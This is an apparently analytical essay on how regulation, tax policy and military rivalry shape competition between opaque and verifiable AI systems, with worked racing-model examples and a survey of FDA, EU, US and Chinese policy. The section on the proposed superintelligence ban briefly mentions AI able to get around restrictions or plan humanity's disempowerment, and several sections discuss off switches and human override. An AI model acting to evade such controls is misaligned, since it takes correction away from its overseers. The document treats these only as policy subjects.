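The FDA must authorise most medical devices before they can be sold in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Until 2019, the AI devices it authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input and do not change with use.

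This put systems that keep learning from new patients at a disadvantage, but it did not help readable models, because a neural network with frozen weights is as fixed as a points card. The main route to market, 510(k) clearance, may even have helped opaque models. It requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The earlier device can be opaque too, so every clearance gives makers of later opaque devices another product to use for comparison.

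Companies had little trouble getting opaque systems through FDA review. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted ten AI devices authorised in the decade after 1995, and 253 in 2024 alone. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, the FDA's list had 1,614 entries by September 5, 2026, and 1,553 of them had gone through the 510(k) pathway. Most are for radiology, where neural networks are the usual way to analyse images.

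Even a fixed model may get worse, because the world around it changes. Hatherley gives the example of a hospital that replaces its records software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. A celebrity's diagnosis can also bring in many new patients worried about a rare condition, unlike the patients in the training data.

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting device makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes how they will modify a device and test the result. Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022, but by 2025 only 10.2% of new AI clearances included a plan, according to IntuitionLabs. Patryk Dabek and colleagues called the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

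Makers can also make some changes without a plan or a new clearance, and they initially judge whether a change is significant enough to need one. Established companies benefit most from this system because they can compare a new device with their own earlier ones.

Even without a rule, hospitals have a good reason to prefer fixed models. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters identical symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer one isn't necessarily better. People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it, and an update can sharply reduce their joint accuracy until they relearn this. In a change plan, the maker tells the FDA how it will test the new version, but the plan doesn't explain to the doctor why the diagnosis changed.

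American law has one exemption for readable medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to doctors can avoid device regulation if the doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that matches a patient's records to published treatment guidelines might qualify. Software that analyses medical images does not, however readable it is, so the exemption leaves out the largest part of the market. A vendor of an opaque model might also try to qualify by describing its method and training data, and the FDA would then have to decide whether that description lets a doctor review the basis for a recommendation.

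### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many industries and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers must manage risks, write technical documentation before sale, build in automatic logging and state how accurate the system is. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system must be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output.

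The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its decisions and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two qualified people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

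An opaque model can meet these requirements through documentation and procedures. A company that sells a neural network for ranking job applicants could report its tests, name the groups for which it is less accurate, log every ranking and give recruiters an override button. The company has to describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but a recruiter could probably provide one without knowing how the network weighed the application.

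For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider also assesses its own compliance before sale, so outsiders may never see the documentation unless a regulator asks for it. A provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives providers a strong reason to keep good records, but not to choose a readable model.

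The main requirements have not taken effect yet. The table uses the dates in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring and education software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

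Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Parliament voted on it on June 16, 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments took effect that July.

The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in mid-2025. They had a reasonable point, because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. But the amendments also narrowed the law. AI in machinery, for example, now mostly falls under the machinery industry's own rules.

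The act also gives vendors a reason to leave opaque systems unchanged. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without additional obligations as long as its design doesn't materially change. An opaque hiring program launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without them, while a readable competitor launched in January 2028 would have to comply in full.

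### Banning stronger systems

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit the most capable AI, and so leave the market to weaker systems. Its definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

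According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Developers would then need a federal charter.

Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' interpretable model, took less than a hundredth of that many operations to train. But DeepSeek-V3, an opaque model from 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ and would also fall below the threshold. A computing limit therefore protects models trained with less computing, whether or not they are interpretable. The limit also restricts ability less as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model trained just under the limit in three years would match one trained with almost 8 × 10²⁵ operations today.

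The bill makes this kind of evasion harder by listing six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" based on what a system can do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The characteristics include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

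Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, since its sponsors have described current models as able to do both. Sanders and Casar may not see that as a flaw, because they want to pause advanced development anyway. The list is also a problem for verifiable AI, because a system can have the listed traits no matter how well people can check it. An AI that writes machine-checked proofs about software could greatly accelerate AI research, and so could Scientist AI if it worked as planned. Violations, whether reckless or deliberate, carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, which could discourage small vendors from building anything close to what the bill bans.

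Makers of narrow products would benefit most from the bill, and frontier developers would lose most. But some of the developers' employees support it, including people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Fortune gives the bill little chance of passing the Republican-majority Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, has campaigned since 2025 against politicians who favour strict AI laws.

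By November, Casar was also promoting a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It might attract some Republicans, but it would protect limited systems less, because an opaque model that did not improve itself could still compete with them.

#### Aguirre's tiers

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposed a more gradual scheme that classifies AI by autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems strong in only one or two of these would face relatively light rules, while those strong in all three would need much stronger evidence of safety to be approved. Aguirre would also prohibit training a system with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until countries agreed to lift the limits.

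Developers of systems that are strong in all three would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they took reasonable care. If such a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, its developer's expected cost would be $10 million a year. Developers of narrower systems could avoid that liability, which would help them compete. But a developer worth $1 billion could pay only a tenth of the damage, so its expected cost would be $1 million a year. Aguirre would also hold executives personally liable, but few could cover the other $9 billion.

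A company could try to stay in a lower tier by selling a passive model and letting customers add the short program that turns it into an agent. Regulators would have to judge the model and the program together, which is difficult when different people supply them. Under Aguirre's scheme, which is still a proposal, frontier developers have the most to lose and makers of specialised tools the most to gain.

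### Tax incentives

Governments can also support safer AI without banning anything. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. They argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making their systems powerful as on making them safe, because they keep the profits while the public bears the worst risks. Tax incentives could make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, so they should meet less resistance from people who worry about falling behind China.

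A tax credit for safety research would probably be too small by itself to change the balance between spending on safety and spending on capability. A company that spends $10 billion on capability and $100 million on safety would get back $25 million at the orphan drug credit's current rate of 25%. Even if it then doubled its safety research, it would still spend 50 times as much on capability.

Subsidies for customers would affect competition more directly. The table applies the earlier pricing model to a market where nobody values verifiability and every buyer of the verifiable product gets the same subsidy.

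| Value of extra performance | Subsidy | Net advantage of opaque product | Verifiable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 | 0% |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 33% |
| 3 to 6 | 1 | 2 to 5 | 11% |
| 3 to 6 | 3 | 0 to 3 | 33% |

A subsidy of 1 gives the verifiable product a third of the market, but when the performance gap triples, the subsidy must triple to keep that share. A legislature that had to raise the subsidy every year might soon stop, much as Congress cut the orphan drug credit when it needed money for something else.

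Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research. Zhao Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that when China offered tax cuts to firms that spent enough on research, about a quarter of the reported increase was other spending relabelled as research. Safety research would be especially hard to audit because some of it makes products better. For example, training language models on human feedback made them safer and much more useful to customers.

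### Incumbents and better products

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a few firms with a lot to gain will lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. Complicated rules can protect large firms even if those firms didn't ask for them. Documentation that costs €200,000 takes up 20% of revenue for a company with annual sales of €1 million, but 0.02% for one with sales of €1 billion. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers of advertising and other tools. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%.

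Lawmakers can reduce this effect. The AI Act lets smaller companies use simplified documentation, and in an earlier U.S. bill on extreme AI risks, senators wrote that new requirements should "not bar new entrants". The effect also depends on what a law requires. A documentation requirement favours today's largest AI companies, but because they sell opaque systems, a requirement that systems be readable would shut them out of part of the market until they developed readable ones.

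The other main objection is that carve-outs deny people better products. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman examined a 1962 law that required drug companies to prove their drugs worked. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and Peltzman concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that fewer new drugs were also appearing in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of the decline.

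The same loss could occur in medical AI. Suppose an opaque system finds 90 of every 100 tumours and a readable one finds 85. Suppose also that doctors can improve only on the readable system's results, because they can see what it overlooked. If they find six more tumours, the total is 91, and a rule that requires readability saves lives. If they find only two more, the total is 87, and the rule causes three more tumours in every 100 to be missed. A regulator could settle the question with a trial that compares doctors using each system, and repeat it when either system improves.

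A trial like that does not settle cases where the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A company may be happy with an AI agent that saves it money but has a small chance of damaging other companies' computers. Supporters of bans and strict liability argue that customers' preferences are a poor guide here, as drivers' preferences are for limits on exhaust fumes. But that argument supports restricting whatever causes the harm, and a readable agent with the same access to other companies' computers could cause it too.

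## Military and strategic rivalry between states

A country's laws can keep opaque AI systems out of its own hospitals, but they do not bind a rival's army. If governments expect weapons with fewer limits to win wars, they may accept risks that they would not let a company take. Formal models show when such a race becomes dangerous, but they only partly match military practice, because an unpredictable weapon can also harm the side that uses it.

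### Trading safety for a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

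A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2, e is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both are fully safe, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance by about 5 percentage points, which adds about 0.05 to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. Cutting safety therefore brings no net gain, so both teams stay fully safe.

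If µ is 1, the same cut raises the chance of winning by about 10 points, and it does pay. Both teams then keep cutting until s is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With n teams, the general result is

s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

With five teams and µ at 2, each team expects to win only a fifth of the time. It therefore has less to lose by taking risks, and safety falls to 0.4.

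Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1. With e at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 1.1 and a 60% risk of disaster. The weaker team can match that score only by giving up all precautions. If the leader were any safer, the weaker team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. If e is 0.5, the weaker team minds losing less, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.8.

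The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ at 2 to show the average chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

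The 2013 model's finding that knowledge of capabilities raises risk is awkward for supporters of verifiable AI, since a system that outsiders can check may also show them how capable its owner is. Later models suggest the opposite. In 2022 Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ in part because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once, whereas firms that set their pace over time can respond to what they see each other do.

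### How quickly safety gets harder

In the 2013 model, a unit of safety always costs a unit of score. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the price vary. Each actor buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Performance p and safety s are

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ).

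Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and s is the odds that the actor does not cause a disaster. A, B, α and β are constants. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the actor uses more computing for safety.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and an actor with 9-to-1 odds of avoiding disaster (a 90% chance) quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding disaster improve to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If θ is 2, they fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, despite the extra spending on safety.

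For identical rivals, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely if θ is above α/β and less likely if it is below. Nobody has measured θ for military AI, and it probably varies by task. The decline of readable reasoning in frontier models suggests that θ is high for monitoring them, while AI-written proofs suggest that it is low for software that people can specify exactly.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one actor can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be safe. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by narrowing the gap between rivals. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that discounts for actors who pass a safety audit would probably work better, but these require systems that auditors can check.

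Both models describe a single contest with one winner. Competition over most weapons is different. A better drone, for example, may give an army an advantage for only a few months, so states are less tempted to risk everything to get it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) nevertheless argues that the United States and China are already minimising the safety tax in their race towards general AI, because each fears coming second. The two countries' military policies offer a partial test of that claim.

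### What American policy requires

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that it should be traceable and governable. Traceability requires that the staff who work with a system understand it appropriately and that people can audit its methods, data sources and design. Governability requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Neither principle requires a readable model, because a neural network can meet both if engineers document its training and fit an off switch.

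The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers must verify the hardware and software and test weapons in realistic conditions. Operators must be able to see which actions the system will perform and know how to deactivate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The primer also notes that the directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, one of the areas where AI has improved fastest.

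In 2026 the government put more emphasis on speed. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January AI strategy treats "responsible AI" as one of the obstacles to remove and requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". On June 5, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum also bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. The military therefore wants its own officers, not its suppliers, to be able to switch off the AI it uses.

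Senator Ruben Gallego objected that a hurried revision could endanger American troops. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use judgement. The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for a narrower one.

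Some senators want stricter rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal that would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The last requirement comes closest to demanding a readable system. An opaque targeting network could record its inputs and scores, but nobody could read its logic from them, so compliance would largely depend on whether the Pentagon accepted a post-hoc explanation. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but that the bill does not define the human judgement it requires for other attacks.

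### Chinese policy

China has published general principles but no public directive as detailed as the Pentagon's. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expect. The ban would apparently cover only weapons with all five features, so a weapon that could be switched off would be exempt.

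In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That year, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by officers and defence researchers in China, and found that many considered current AI too hard to trust and explain for use in combat. Outsiders can't tell how much these doubts affect what the Chinese military buys.

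Both countries still require human control, so neither's policy fits the prediction that rivals will abandon safety altogether. But both word the requirement loosely enough to allow most of the weapons they might want.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command that would bring the American military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component. The Pentagon aims for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7.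 Congress still has to authorise the command, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if it does not.

The command's mission includes quickly building large numbers of affordable drones and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons used cost the United States. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or human control, though most of them deal with setting up the organisation.

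Mass production could make verification cheaper per drone, since a proof that costs $20 million adds only $200 to the price of each one if the military buys 100,000. Verification time is the harder problem. If engineers change the software every two weeks to defeat new jamming and a full check takes eight weeks, soldiers must either use unchecked software or fly with a version four updates old. AI-written proofs could speed up checks of navigation limits and communications, but not of target recognition, which nobody knows how to specify.

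### The Geneva talks

On November 21, 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding.

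Campaigners counted 98 states, a majority of those participating, that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

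The experts already have a draft to work from. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Dutch chair had developed it since 2024 and that more than 70 states considered it a good enough basis for negotiations. The draft's supporters still need the agreement of the countries with the most to lose from limits, as one would expect from the racing models.

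### Why commanders want predictable weapons

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later criticised the system's largely automatic operation and recommended giving operators more control. That change would be worthwhile even if no rival made it, because the system had killed American and allied airmen.

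The racing models include disasters that strike everyone but leave out smaller failures that reduce a military's own strength. Senator Gallego's office lists friendly fire among his concerns, along with the risk that an enemy could provoke an accident to make allies withdraw permission to use their bases and airspace.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) agree that opacity creates operational risks as well as moral ones, since soldiers use a system less effectively if they cannot predict or trust it. But they argue that experienced people can often compensate. If an opaque system flags an unarmed man as a threat, an operator can watch the video and see that he has no weapon. An autonomous weapon with the same fault might kill him, possibly when it is out of radio range and nobody can stop it.

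Militaries have more reason to demand predictable weapons than readable ones. Commanders can learn what a weapon will do from thousands of realistic trials, even if they don't understand how it works. A readable weapon can also perform badly, as with a pressure mine, which is easy to understand but cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Readability becomes more useful when a weapon faces conditions nobody tested, which happens often in war because the enemy tries to create them.

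### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Around 1960, members of Congress found that American bombs at allied bases in Europe were lightly guarded, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons there. Some officers worried that a broken lock or a missing code could leave a weapon useless in a war. The Soviet Union later developed similar controls, and Pakistan says it uses coded locks too.

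The locks show that states will limit even their most powerful weapons without waiting for a treaty. American officials described the idea publicly, hoping the Soviet Union would copy it, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries.

But nuclear locks reduced military capability unusually little. If one lock in 1,000 fails, an arsenal of 1,000 weapons loses one on average, and the rest keep their full range and explosive power. States resisted locks where they would have weakened their forces more. American missile submarines, which might lose contact with their government during a war, went without them for decades, and British submarine crews can still launch without a code.

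Drones, like submarines, can lose contact with their commanders. If an operator must approve every strike, a drone cannot attack once the enemy jams its radio, and jamming is routine in Ukraine. The same kind of limit has little effect on the usefulness of a nuclear bomb in a guarded bunker, but it can make a drone useless for part of a battle.

### When a verifiable limit helps a state

If a state would suffer most of the harm from a failure of its own weapons, it benefits from limiting them whatever its rivals do. If the harm would fall mainly on others, the state usually needs something in return, such as a matching limit on a rival.

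The 2013 racing model can be used to estimate the value of such a bargain. In one case, there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and the teams have no knowledge of capabilities.

| Situation | Safety of A | Safety of B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both keep an agreement | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A secretly cheats | 0.82 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

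An agreement doubles both teams' payoffs, but each team does slightly better by cheating if the other trusts it. If inspectors could check the safety levels, neither team could cheat unnoticed. If nobody can check a team's system, that team can't credibly promise safety, even if it intends to be safe. The ability to make credible promises is the strongest strategic reason for a state to want verifiable AI.

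Arms control has worked best for things that are easy to count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of nuclear missiles and inspected each other's bases. But a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner can add or remove that requirement with a software update. A secure chip could report which version of the software a drone is running, but inspectors would still need to examine that version and trust the chip.

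The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often exposes weaknesses that a rival could attack. Formal verification might reduce this problem for software. In principle, a state could prove, without revealing how its drones find targets, that they never fire outside a given area. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the proof applies to the drones the state actually uses.

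Rivals will not make concessions in return for a limit they cannot check. Such a limit may still help the state that adopts it avoid accidents, but otherwise it only reduces performance. A published limit can even help an enemy. If the enemy knows that a drone will not fire within 200 metres of a hospital, it may put its launchers there. A state may still accept this military disadvantage to obey the law or protect civilians.

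### Opacity as a strategic asset

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that states cultivate opaque AI rather than merely tolerate it. Governments treat details of a model's design and training data as security secrets, and companies use secrecy to stay ahead. Tran notes that even the EU's AI Act permits disclosure only when it is "strictly necessary".

These examples mostly concern secrecy, which is different from a system being unreadable to its own builders. A state can classify a targeting program that its engineers understand and still get all the benefits of secrecy. It gains much less from not understanding its own weapons. An enemy that captured an opaque network might find it harder to study, but could still test it repeatedly to find inputs that fool it. Officials might also blame an unexplained machine for an unlawful killing, though this would benefit them more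 than the army.

American policy supports this distinction. The Pentagon wants auditable methods and tested behaviour for its own use, and the Senate proposal would add records of how weapons choose their targets. None of this requires the United States to show China anything. A military can therefore use verifiable systems in secret, but that secrecy blocks the outside checks that would let them support a treaty.

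Tran expects countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India to gain influence by certifying systems and mediating between rivals that cannot verify each other. The Geneva talks are a discouraging early test for mediators in general. The Netherlands led work on the draft, Switzerland chaired the conference, and seven small and medium-sized countries led the push for a binding treaty. They were able to provide a text and a process, but could not get the United States and Russia to consent.
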